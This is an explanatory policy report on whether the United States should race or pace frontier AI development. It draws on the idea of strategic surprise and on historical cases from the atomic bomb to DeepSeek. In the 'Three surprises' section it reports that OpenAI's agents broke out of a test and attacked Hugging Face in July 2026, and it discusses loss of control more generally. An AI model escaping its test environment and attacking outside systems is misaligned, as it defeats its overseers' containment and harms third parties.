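# Should the United States race ahead on AI or pace its development? The arguments and the fear of strategic surprise

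## What racing, pacing and strategic surprise mean

American companies build many of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and Americans disagree about how fast those companies should go. Some hold that the country is safest if it reaches very powerful AI before anyone else, especially China. Others hold that speed is the main danger, because AI could become powerful before anyone knows how to control it. People on both sides worry that a government could suddenly find its plans worthless, but they disagree about what would cause this and how to prevent it.

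### A scale from racing to a moratorium

Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to reach a decisive capability before a rival, and accepting less time for safety work. Pacing means deliberately developing the most advanced systems more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. A moratorium is a complete stop to developing AI above a stated capability, by one country or by agreement. These positions lie on a scale, and few people are at either extreme.

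The Trump administration is near the racing end. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described the president's stance as "all gas, no brakes". Kratsios (2026), the White House's science policy director, took a similar line in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalling Vice President J.D. Vance's effort a year earlier to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Yet the same government has restricted the release of some models, though not their development. Export controls took two of Anthropic's models out of service for several weeks, Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of one of its own after officials examined its capabilities.

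In September 2026 the White House also obtained a one-page safety pact from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and board oversight. The pact is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing. Racing is therefore compatible with a good deal of safety work, as long as that work does not determine the pace of development.

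The best-known advocate of pacing is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing means companies take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. It "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed three steps: evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies and governments in democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well.

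Pacing does not require the United States to give up its lead, which Amodei expects coordinated pacing to preserve. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, and wants to maintain export controls, the American limits on what China can buy. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who favors racing, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China, according to a Reuters report cited by Qi (2026) in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. Johnson and Amodei both reject a moratorium and want the United States ahead, but they disagree over whether the companies can be trusted to regulate themselves and whether the country can keep its lead while going slower than it could.

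In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", which made a milder request than Amodei's. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that pacing would need, arguing that no single company or country can slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause.

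Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) took its headline from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. Reliable evidence that the rival is holding back is therefore enough to stop the race in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma it only makes racing more tempting, and an agreement needs penalties to hold.

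At the far end of the scale, Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. "I would rather be safe than sorry", he told colleagues in a speech reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). A pause on advanced AI would bind companies at once. A ban on superintelligence alone would bind them only when they came near it, so a country could in principle race until then. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, asks only for a ban on superintelligence; the AI Safety Newsletter put its signatories at over 50,000. Proposals for a "moratorium" can therefore differ in where they set the threshold and whom they bind.

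### The technical terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Today's frontier models will be ordinary by next year, as more capable ones are developed.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Companies' definitions vary. OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This definition sets a higher bar than matching humans, but for a narrower range of tasks.

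Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but the federal government now uses the term more broadly. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order borrows its definition from an existing statute on AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, which would include a spam filter. A federal promise to lead the world in "Super Intelligence" therefore refers to AI in general, while Sanders's proposed ban concerns superintelligence in the narrower sense, which nobody has yet built.

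Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round of development. Amodei dates a marked acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026 and attributes it mainly to this process. This matters to both camps because, if each round shortens the next, a small lead might grow into a large one and there is less time to check each new system.

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and can no longer be corrected or stopped. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as finding it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Wang's claim depends largely on the word "unconstrained", since Amodei's November proposals include speed limits meant to prevent the process from running in full.

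Compute is the computing power available to train AI models, run experiments and operate finished models. It depends on physical chips, so export controls can limit it. Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger model. It gives a follower some of the leader's capability without all of the leader's expense, so it is one way around a shortage of compute.

A country's lead can also mean two things, either how many months its models are ahead in capability or how many times more compute it has than its rival. A country could have several times its rival's compute and still be only a few months ahead in capability.

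### What makes a technological surprise strategic

Soldiers and intelligence officers have long used "strategic surprise" to mean something an adversary does to them, such as launching an unexpected attack or using an unknown weapon. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper for Stanford University's Hoover Institution, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) broaden the idea to include surprises that need not come from an adversary. They define a strategic technological surprise as a development in technology that unexpectedly and significantly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and thereby requires a major response. They argue that a technology may be so transformative that its impact matters more than who made it, and that disruption can happen without anyone intending it.

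Their criteria start with who or what causes the surprise. An adversary that gains a power-altering capability can deliver a strategic surprise even if the United States had the same capability first. This counts against a simple version of the racing argument, in which being first prevents surprise. Most perpetrators in the historical cases meant to catch someone unprepared, but some did not. Ukraine, for example, surprised its own European allies with its resilience after the Russian invasion of 2022.

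A surprise is strategic only if those caught unprepared include a decision maker responsible for overall policy on the matter, whether or not specialists expected it. The release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 shocked Washington's policy community, while most AI researchers took it in stride. Officials can miss a development despite warnings because the warnings came too early, the event seemed improbable, more immediate threats took up their time, or the news did not suit their agenda.

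The disruption must also be deep and widespread in at least one domain, upsetting the existing balance and the usual ways of doing things. Langan Riekhof and Lin consider weapons of mass destruction the clearest case because their mere existence makes adversaries rework plans and alliances.

Finally, a surprise is strategic if it warrants a major reaction or shift in policy, such as new institutions or a large transfer of resources. Langan Riekhof and Lin therefore conclude that calling a development strategic is "a somewhat discretionary decision".

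That remark exposes an ambiguity. A development might be strategic because it requires a major response, whether or not the government notices it, or because policymakers react strongly to it, in which case they have partly made it strategic. On the first reading, a government's typical mistake is to overlook a strategic surprise. On the second, a government can create one by treating a modest event as a catastrophe. The definition is more useful if one separates the response an event required from the response it got. Someone who argues that America must race to avoid a strategic surprise is predicting a rival's technology and also, less openly, how Washington would react to learning of it.

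Concealment is only one of the ways surprises come about. Langan Riekhof and Lin's review of past cases turned up four contributing conditions:

- The perpetrator deceives. Russia disguised its preparations for the 2022 invasion as exercises.
- Observers assume the event cannot happen. American analysts saw a Communist buildup in Vietnam before the Tet Offensive of 1968 and did not expect a major attack during the holiday.
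- Leaders are busy with other things, as they were when experts warned of a pandemic before COVID-19.
- Agencies fail to pass fragments of information to one another, as happened before the attacks of September 11, 2001.

Three of these lie on the side of the government that gets the shock. A faster AI program would not repair any of them.

Strategic surprise can come from a discovery itself, its timing, an unforeseen use, the speed at which people adopt it, consequences that take decades to appear, or a combination of several technologies. In Ukraine, for example, soldiers put hobbyists' quadcopter drones to an unforeseen use, scouting and bombing. Langan Riekhof and Lin think the emergence of a new technology is now less likely to cause surprise, because so much research happens in the open. They think the greater risk may be failing to foresee how people will use the technology. According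 to the Hoover Institution's summary, many surprises now start in civilian laboratories and companies. Much of the argument about racing, however, concerns inventions that are secret or come years earlier than expected.

### Three surprises in the AI debate

People who disagree about speed often have different surprises in mind.

One kind of strategic surprise is a rival's hidden breakthrough, in which China or a Chinese company secretly develops a decisive capability and reveals or uses it before the United States can respond. This is closest to the traditional military idea of surprise, in which an adversary deliberately hides something. Supporters of racing fear this kind of surprise most, but it also worries anyone who proposes an international agreement, since a signatory might cheat.

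Another kind of surprise is one's own AI behaving unexpectedly. In this case there is no foreign perpetrator, and the developers are the first to be caught unprepared. The leading example so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Whether this was a strategic surprise by the Hoover criteria depends heavily on the response. OpenAI paused parts of its development. The federal government, in Basu's account, responded to the summer's series of safety failures with the voluntary pact of September, which is hardly a major shift in policy. Amodei concluded from the incident that the whole industry must slow down. The incident did little economic damage, so the disagreement is about whether it revealed a fault that companies can fix as they go or proved that a core assumption about controlling AI was wrong.

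The remaining one is a rival's alarmed reaction to one's own progress. Suppose Chinese leaders come to believe that the United States is close to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. They might cut their own safety work to catch up, or try theft, sabotage or force. American progress would then have surprised Beijing, and Beijing's reaction would surprise Washington. The United States has reacted to a rival's progress in the past. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that the Soviet atomic test of 1949, which came sooner than expected, was among the influences that drove it toward thermonuclear weapons.

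Reassuring a rival is difficult. The Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed for the state-run newspaper *Global Times* saw the American call to slow down and the American refusal of a moratorium as the same policy of containing China. Such commentary in state media is weak evidence of what the leadership believes, and it does not amount to a threat. But it suggests that Beijing would not automatically see an American slowdown designed to protect the American lead as restraint.

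Moving faster reduces some of these dangers and increases others. Racing gives some protection against a hidden breakthrough, because a country that is far ahead has less to fear from a rival's sudden jump. It also leaves the country less time to understand its own systems and gives the rival more cause for alarm. Pacing allows more time for that understanding but leaves a smaller lead if the rival keeps going. How to weigh these effects depends on facts about the lead, the technology and the rival that neither camp can take for granted.

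### The choice in December 2026

The choice remains unsettled because the companies, the White House and Congress disagree while the technology speeds up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". At the start of December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. But Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies' competing incentives could make them unlikely to slow down voluntarily. President Trump, by contrast, has refused to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with its leader, Xi Jinping, as The Star reported in October in *Trump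 rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Sanders will try again in January with a Senate majority behind him, according to Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*.

Someone who has to judge between racing and pacing needs answers to these questions, roughly in this order:

1. When technology surprised the United States in the past, how did it react, and did the reaction fit the event?
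2. What would have to be true for the fastest development to be the safest?
3. What would have to be true for speed to be the main danger?
4. How large is the American lead, in months and in compute, and how much could a rival hide?
5. What would the first country to build superintelligence actually gain, and could it keep it?
6. Given those gains and the risk of disaster, when does racing pay better than pausing?
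7. Does learning more about a rival's progress make a race safer or more reckless?
8. What would slowing down cost the United States, and what could it do in advance to soften a surprise?
9. Which of these answers rest on evidence, and which on assumptions that could easily be wrong?

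## How past technological surprises shaped American decisions

Since 1940 Washington has both overestimated and underestimated its rivals' technology. It raced against a German atomic bomb and a Soviet missile lead, neither of which existed. It failed to foresee the Soviet atomic test of 1949 and, later, the size of the Soviet germ weapons program. Historians now know fairly well what each rival had and when, so one can compare that record with what officials feared.

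### The race against a German bomb

Physicists in several countries saw in 1939 that nuclear fission might make a bomb possible. In 1940 two refugees in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out that a bomb would take kilograms of highly enriched uranium, not tons. A British committee confirmed the result in July 1941, and President Roosevelt approved further work that October. German chemists had discovered fission and the physicist Werner Heisenberg was still in Germany, so American and British scientists assumed that the Germans were also working on a bomb and might be ahead.

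Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg in 1942 what resources he needed, Heisenberg named so small a sum that Speer decided the physicists weren't serious. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Nuclear Museum, 2018), the historian cites an estimate that the entire German project had about 1,000 people. After the war the British held Heisenberg and his colleagues at Farm Hall, a country house fitted with hidden microphones. Heisenberg at first refused to believe the radio news of Hiroshima, and he was unclear about how much fissile material a bomb would need. Historians still disagree about whether he had miscalculated, lacked interest or held back on purpose.

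General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a mission called Alsos to Europe to find out how far Germany had progressed toward an atomic bomb. In November 1944, its members seized papers in Strasbourg which showed that Germany was not close to having one. The American project did not slow down. It had already spent much of its eventual $2 billion, and the United States was still at war with Japan.

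The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1941, when nobody outside Germany could check whether it was justified. The consequences of the error are harder to judge. The Manhattan Project gave the United States the bomb four years before any other country, but it also changed the plans of the Soviet Union, which had barely started its own project. Holloway calculates that the Soviet project in early 1945 was no larger than the German one, and in May its leaders asked for only 400 more people for their main laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, most of them in mining and construction. Current proposals for a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI are named after an effort to beat Germany to the bomb, though Germany had already given up the race.

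### The Soviet test of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, at least five years earlier than American intelligence had expected, according to Langan Riekhof and Lin. Five years looks a little high. The July 1948 CIA memorandum they cite gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, complained at the time that American intelligence had been off by three years.

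Scientists had predicted the Soviet bomb much more accurately. The physicist Herbert York (1975) pointed out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that at the end of the war most American atomic scientists thought the Soviets would need four or five years, and they took four years and six weeks. Many officials had forgotten this forecast or never heard it, and a Soviet bomb did not fit their picture of a backward country. The test was late by Moscow's own schedule, because Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, had originally promised a bomb in 1947.

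Washington did not take into account the help the Soviets had received from espionage and new uranium deposits. Klaus Fuchs, a spy at the Los Alamos laboratory, had given them a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, which they copied. Groves claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's supply of uranium and thorium, but in 1946 Soviet prospectors found large uranium deposits in their zone of Germany. Holloway remarks that once uranium became a priority, people found it in all sorts of geological conditions.

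The test's main effect on American policy was to start an argument about what to build next. It did not immediately give Moscow a usable arsenal.

### The hydrogen bomb debate

A hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super", would use an atomic bomb to ignite a much larger fusion reaction. American physicists had studied the idea since 1942 without finding a workable design. After the Soviet test, Edward Teller, McMahon and Atomic Energy Commission member Lewis Strauss pressed for a crash program to build one. The Commission asked its scientific advisers for their opinion.

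The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met for two days at the end of October. Its members gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. They objected to the bomb because adding more deuterium, a cheap fuel, would make the explosion as large as anyone liked, so it would mainly be a means of exterminating civilians.

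All eight members present opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed about the terms. Six wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the Super. They argued that an American program would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that the large American stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective a reply as a Super. Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because existing instruments would probably detect a test.

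The committee also wanted more fissionable material, more atomic weapons for battlefield use, and work on the "booster", which uses a small fusion reaction to strengthen an atomic bomb. In today's terms, the majority wanted a moratorium on one weapon while speeding up the rest of the program.

In *The Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman*, David Lilienthal (1949) reported that the Commission had split three to two. He, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against the Super. Lilienthal thought that Americans already relied too heavily on atomic weapons as a cheap answer to every security problem. Smyth observed that a decision to refrain is easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls and build the Super if that failed. All five accepted that the Soviets could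 probably build one about as fast as the Americans.

Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, argued for going ahead. He thought it unwise to give up unilaterally any weapon an enemy could be expected to have. He wrote that the Kremlin would not believe an American renunciation and might take a later reversal during a crisis as a sign of hostile intent. He also answered the Commission's warning that perhaps ten Supers might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, citing new studies that raised the number to many hundreds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called sole Soviet possession "intolerable" and added that American restraint would not stop anyone else.

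McMahon, in *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, found an inconsistency in the scientists' position. They held that ordinary atomic bombs could adequately answer a Super, yet they singled out the Super for special horror. McMahon argued that if it was a new order of weapon, atomic bombs could not match it. By his figures, it would take 143 of them to equal one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles. He was also scathing about the pledge, since the United States had insisted for three years on inspection of atomic weapons and would now be accepting a bare promise on something worse. He still wanted international control, and urged Truman to go before the United Nations and use the world's revulsion to press Moscow into accepting it.

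Both men overestimated the Soviet program. Strauss thought it might be close to completion, and McMahon thought Stalin might have a Super in two years or less. Only a few Soviet physicists were working on the problem, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. They had recommended in the summer of 1949 that the work go ahead, but Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the project, had done nothing because he was preoccupied with the atomic test.

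Truman made his decision about the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950. In a letter to Lilienthal, he told the Commission to assess whether the weapon was feasible and left the scale and pace for later (*Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, 2023). He publicly announced that work would continue on all atomic weapons, "including the so-called hydrogen or super-bomb" (quoted in History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*).

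Within four days of the announcement, a Soviet special committee was discussing the hydrogen bomb, and on 26 February the government ordered a one-megaton weapon, as German Goncharov (1996) recounts from Soviet records in *The Race Accelerates*. In his covering letter to Stalin, Beria gave the American program as the reason. York, writing before these records were open, believed that the two countries had started at about the same time. The newer evidence shows that Truman's decision sped up a Soviet effort that already existed but had little priority.

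The United States tested a ten-megaton device in November 1952. The Soviets tested a bomb of about 400 kilotons in August 1953, but its design limited how powerful it could be made. They tested a true superbomb, with a yield of 1.6 megatons, in November 1955.

To judge whether the Soviets would have exploited American restraint, York, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, imagined that the United States had followed the committee's advice and the Soviets had ignored it. In his worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested a superbomb in late 1955. But their August 1953 test would already have alarmed Washington into starting a crash program, with better computers and more theory behind it, and the United States would have had its own superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956. A gap of a few months would not have mattered, because turning a prototype into an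 arsenal takes years. In the meantime, the United States would have had the 500-kiloton atomic bomb it actually tested in 1952. In the case York thought most probable, the Soviets would have built their superbomb years later, because there would have been no American test to show them that a better design existed.

Soviet evidence supports part of this. Holloway found that the Soviets did not know how powerful the 1952 explosion was and were not sure it was thermonuclear, so it taught them less than York supposed. But Goncharov confirms that the huge American test of March 1954 convinced Soviet physicists that an efficient design existed, and they found their own within weeks.

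York's confidence that atomic bombs would have been enough is more open to question, and McMahon was right that the Super would change the balance. Holloway cites a Russian study which concluded that the United States could not have won a war against the Soviet Union with the roughly 1,000 atomic bombs it had in 1953, but that its 1957 arsenal, which included thermonuclear weapons, could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert.

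Few who have studied Stalin think he would have matched American restraint. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bombs, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria would have seen such restraint as a trick or as weakness and gone ahead either way. Holloway had similar doubts in his book on the Soviet bomb because of Stalin's character, according to a notice in Amok Dispatch. But McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books that neither government ever raised an alternative with the other, and that a real chance of arms control may have been lost. Rabi's idea came closest to a test ban, with the bomb to follow only if talks failed. Both camps ignored it, according to a review of Bundy's later history, also in The New York Review.

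Most likely, Stalin would have exploited American restraint, but slowly, and the United States could have caught up. This conclusion depends on the United States being able to detect Soviet tests and having a large arsenal to rely on in the meantime.

### Sputnik, the missile gap and ARPA

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Ron Lehman explains in *"Sputnik-like" Events* (2016) that experts had expected the launch, Moscow had announced its plans, and the satellite had no immediate military use. The American public was unprepared because its government had told it to expect the United States to launch first. In December, the Navy's rocket blew up on the launch pad. The United States reached orbit in January 1958 only because the Army had quietly continued a competing program that Washington had told it to stop.

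A rocket that can launch a satellite can also carry a warhead to another continent, and many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of such missiles. In 1958 American intelligence judged that the Soviets could have 500 by 1961 or 1962. In September 1961, after spy satellites had photographed the likely sites, American intelligence estimated that they had 10 to 25 launchers. The real number was about four. Analysts had projected what Soviet factories could produce instead of what they were producing, and Nikita Khrushchev had boasted of missiles he didn't have because he wanted Washington to believe in a breakthrough that had not happened.

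Fear of a missile gap dominated the election of 1960. It also made spy flights over Soviet territory more urgent, and when the Soviets shot down a spy plane that year, a summit on Berlin collapsed. Lehman links Soviet space triumphs to the largest nuclear buildup in history, in which the American stockpile grew from 5,543 weapons in 1957 to 31,255 in 1967. The missile gap can't explain all of that growth, since by Holloway's figures the stockpile had passed 20,000 by 1960. Some of the haste was useful. The Navy cut a submarine under construction in two, inserted a missile section and had the first boats on patrol in 1960 instead of 1965, which gave the country a force that was hard to destroy in a surprise attack. But after the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet leaders decided to match American numbers, and by the mid-1980s they had an estimated 40,000 weapons.

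A more lasting result of Sputnik was the Advanced Research Projects Agency, or ARPA, which the government created in 1958 and later renamed DARPA. Duck of Minerva's *Strategic Surprise?* (2016) describes its task as creating strategic surprise as well as guarding against it. The two go together because an agency that tries out unlikely technologies learns what a rival might do with them. In the 1970s, DARPA and the Air Force began developing aircraft that Soviet radar could barely see. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026) notes that this work drew on the research of a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev.

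The National Academies' committee thinks research spending is best suited to two kinds of surprise, a scientific breakthrough and unexpectedly fast progress. It helps less against a secret project or a new use for an old tool. The committee also recalls that German engineers in the Second World War tested metal strips that confuse radar, then dropped the idea for fear that the British would learn of it and devise a countermeasure. The British developed the strips anyway and used them against Germany. The military historian Michael Handel concluded that a country should assume its enemy knows as much as it does. But the British had also held back their strips for more than a year, for the same reason, with little lasting harm. Handel's rule supports research, which ARPA could do without anyone believing in a missile gap or building thousands of warheads.

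### The Soviet germ weapons program

In 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly expanded its program, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Much of the work was hidden inside a civilian organization, Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a weapons leak but did not grasp the scale of the Soviet program until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program existed in 1992.

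The Soviet germ weapons program is the clearest case of a rival exploiting American restraint. The treaty banning such weapons had no inspectors, and a laboratory that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like one that grows them for vaccines. The United States suffered less harm than one might expect, because the Soviets never used the weapons and American nuclear forces still deterred them. It is also not obvious that an American germ arsenal would have helped. Several Soviet participants later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, so inspections might have reassured both sides.

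### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 works through a problem at length before answering, and it performed nearly as well as the best such model OpenAI had released. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that R1 overturned Washington's assumption that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale.

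DeepSeek had hidden very little. It previewed its reasoning model in November 2024, and in December it published V3, the model underneath R1, with a long technical report that included the figure that later alarmed investors, a training cost of under $6 million. This was the estimated price of renting the chips for V3's final training run, though many people took it for the cost of creating R1. DeepSeek's engineers had stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments. The research firm SemiAnalysis soon estimated that the servers available to the company had cost more than $1 billion. In September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost only about $294,000 more. The engineering was impressive and the last step was cheap, but both depended on a large, conventional investment.

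President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry and told it to compete to win. Amodei argued that V3's cost roughly fit the existing trend, and that the episode made export controls more important. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, worried that a closer race would be worse for safety. People who favored cooperation could reason that if export controls had not kept a Chinese company from coming so close, Washington could not count on a monopoly and should agree on rules.

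Moonshot, a company in Beijing, revived the argument in July 2026 with its model Kimi K3. There had been warning signs this time too. Moonshot had released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and a reasoning version that November, and anyone could download both. A stronger successor was the obvious next step, so only its quality and timing could be a surprise. Advocates of speed conclude from a model like K3 that any American delay helps China, while advocates of cooperation conclude that years of racing have not secured a safe lead. A single release cannot settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on how large the American lead is and how Chinese companies keep up.

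### The two kinds of error, and how AI differs

When the United States overestimated a rival, it spent money on weapons it may not have needed and gave the Soviet Union reasons to build more. Underestimating a rival did not lead to military defeat in these cases. Much of the damage from the 1949 surprise came later, when Washington reacted to its complacency about the first Soviet bomb by becoming too alarmed about the next one.

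That record seems to favor calm, but the United States had room to make mistakes. The atomic stockpile that made restraint look safe in 1949 existed because the country had raced against a German bomb that was never coming. Someone who favors racing can fairly argue that overestimating some threats gave the United States enough of a lead that underestimating others did no harm.

Paying attention to available information would often have done less harm than either error. Scientists had forecast the Soviet bomb, Moscow had announced its satellite plans, and DeepSeek had published its methods. The germ weapons program is the exception, and it should worry anyone who wants a treaty on AI, because a dangerous AI laboratory, like a germ weapons laboratory, is hard to distinguish from a harmless one by its exterior. Training runs also don't produce the ground tremors and airborne debris that can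 reveal a nuclear test.

York's main reassurance is also weaker for AI. He could dismiss a few months' difference because turning a bomb design into an arsenal takes years. A company can copy a finished model in hours and run it on every suitable chip it has, so a short lead could matter more. However, advanced chips are harder to get than uranium proved to be, since a country that lacks them can't find them by prospecting.

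Another difference is that a stored hydrogen bomb did nothing unless someone decided to use it, so the main danger of restraint was that the other side would not reciprocate. If advanced AI can escape its developers' control, a country that slows down to prevent this protects itself from its own systems even if its rival does not slow down.

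## The argument that fast development is the safest course

Slowing down may protect a country from its own AI systems, but advocates of racing doubt that this is worth much if a rival builds the same systems anyway and has them first. They need not be careless about safety to think so. At its strongest, their case is that both courses are dangerous and that speed is the less dangerous one:

1. Very capable AI is coming, whoever builds it (an empirical forecast).
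2. The first country to have it will gain a large advantage over all others (also empirical).
3. China would use that advantage worse than the United States would (partly empirical, but mainly a judgment of value).
4. The United States cannot reliably see how far China has progressed (empirical).
5. Slowing down therefore risks a surprise that the country could never reverse (a conclusion with a judgment of value inside it).

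How the Chinese government treats its citizens is a matter of fact, and the record is bad. The claim that the world would be better off under American than Chinese dominance is a value judgment, which most Americans share and many people elsewhere do not. The conclusion that fast development is the safest course also depends on a less obvious judgment about how much risk of an AI disaster to accept in return for less risk of Chinese dominance. People who agree on every fact could still disagree about that.

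The list also leaves out how China would react. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates the claim that the United States could soon build AI that gives it a decisive strategic advantage from the claim that racing to build it is the best policy even after rivals respond. Debates usually focus on racing and take the rest for granted. But if an American crash program would cause a Chinese one, the forecast that AI is coming "whoever builds it" is partly self-fulfilling.

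Some people who want the United States to compete think that a loss could be reversed. In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch distinguish a race with a finish line, such as a marathon, from one in which a competitor has to stay ahead all the time. They think AI resembles the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, in which a country that fell behind could always build more ships. They still want the United States ahead, because even temporary parity might tempt Xi Jinping to attack Taiwan before the opportunity passed. But they also give the example of Japan, whose leaders attacked in 1941 because they expected to grow more dependent on the United States. China might similarly feel that it had to act now or never if it saw the American lead widening.

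### Regulation as the main threat

David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI "czar" and still advises him, thinks the risks of AI are manageable and that regulation could make the United States lose the race to China. In June 2026 he put the American lead at only six to nine months and warned that overregulation could erase it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). In September he suggested that fears of harm were overblown, saying "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He told companies that wanted to slow down to do so and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He prefers product liability, which makes a company pay for harm its product causes, to a system in which officials approve models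 in advance.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published that July, has a similar outlook. It tells agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related money, and to review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission opened under President Biden. Its introduction compares competition over AI to the space race and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reprinted the introduction with comments from its experts in *Noteworthy* (2025).

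The plan is more careful about safety than its slogans suggest. It says that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it calls for a research program on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack. It also calls for better testing and for intelligence on foreign frontier projects. But all this work is meant to happen alongside development, and the plan never proposes delaying development to wait for the results.

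The plan also says that slow adoption by large organizations limits the benefits of AI more than any shortage of models does. If that is right, Americans could get much of what the plan promises from existing models, and the pace of frontier development matters less than the plan's talk of a race implies.

Sacks has a point when he tells the companies that nobody is stopping them from slowing down. But a company that slows down alone mostly gives up its place at the frontier to another American company, and the country hardly slows. Liability works well when harms are frequent and small enough for a company to pay for, because having to pay gives it a reason to be careful. But a catastrophe could bankrupt the company responsible and leave most victims with nothing. Constantin notes that Europe's strict product liability rules start on 9 December. They should provide some evidence of how well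 liability handles ordinary harms.

Sacks's estimate of the lead also gives a rough idea of how much regulation the country could adopt without losing it. The danger he describes depends heavily on whether a rule delays release or training. If a safety review delayed each model's release by a month while the developer went on training the next one, the frontier would barely slow down. If the review instead stopped training for a month before every new model, the delays would add up and could erase the whole lead after six to nine models.

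### Three assumptions about regulation and speed

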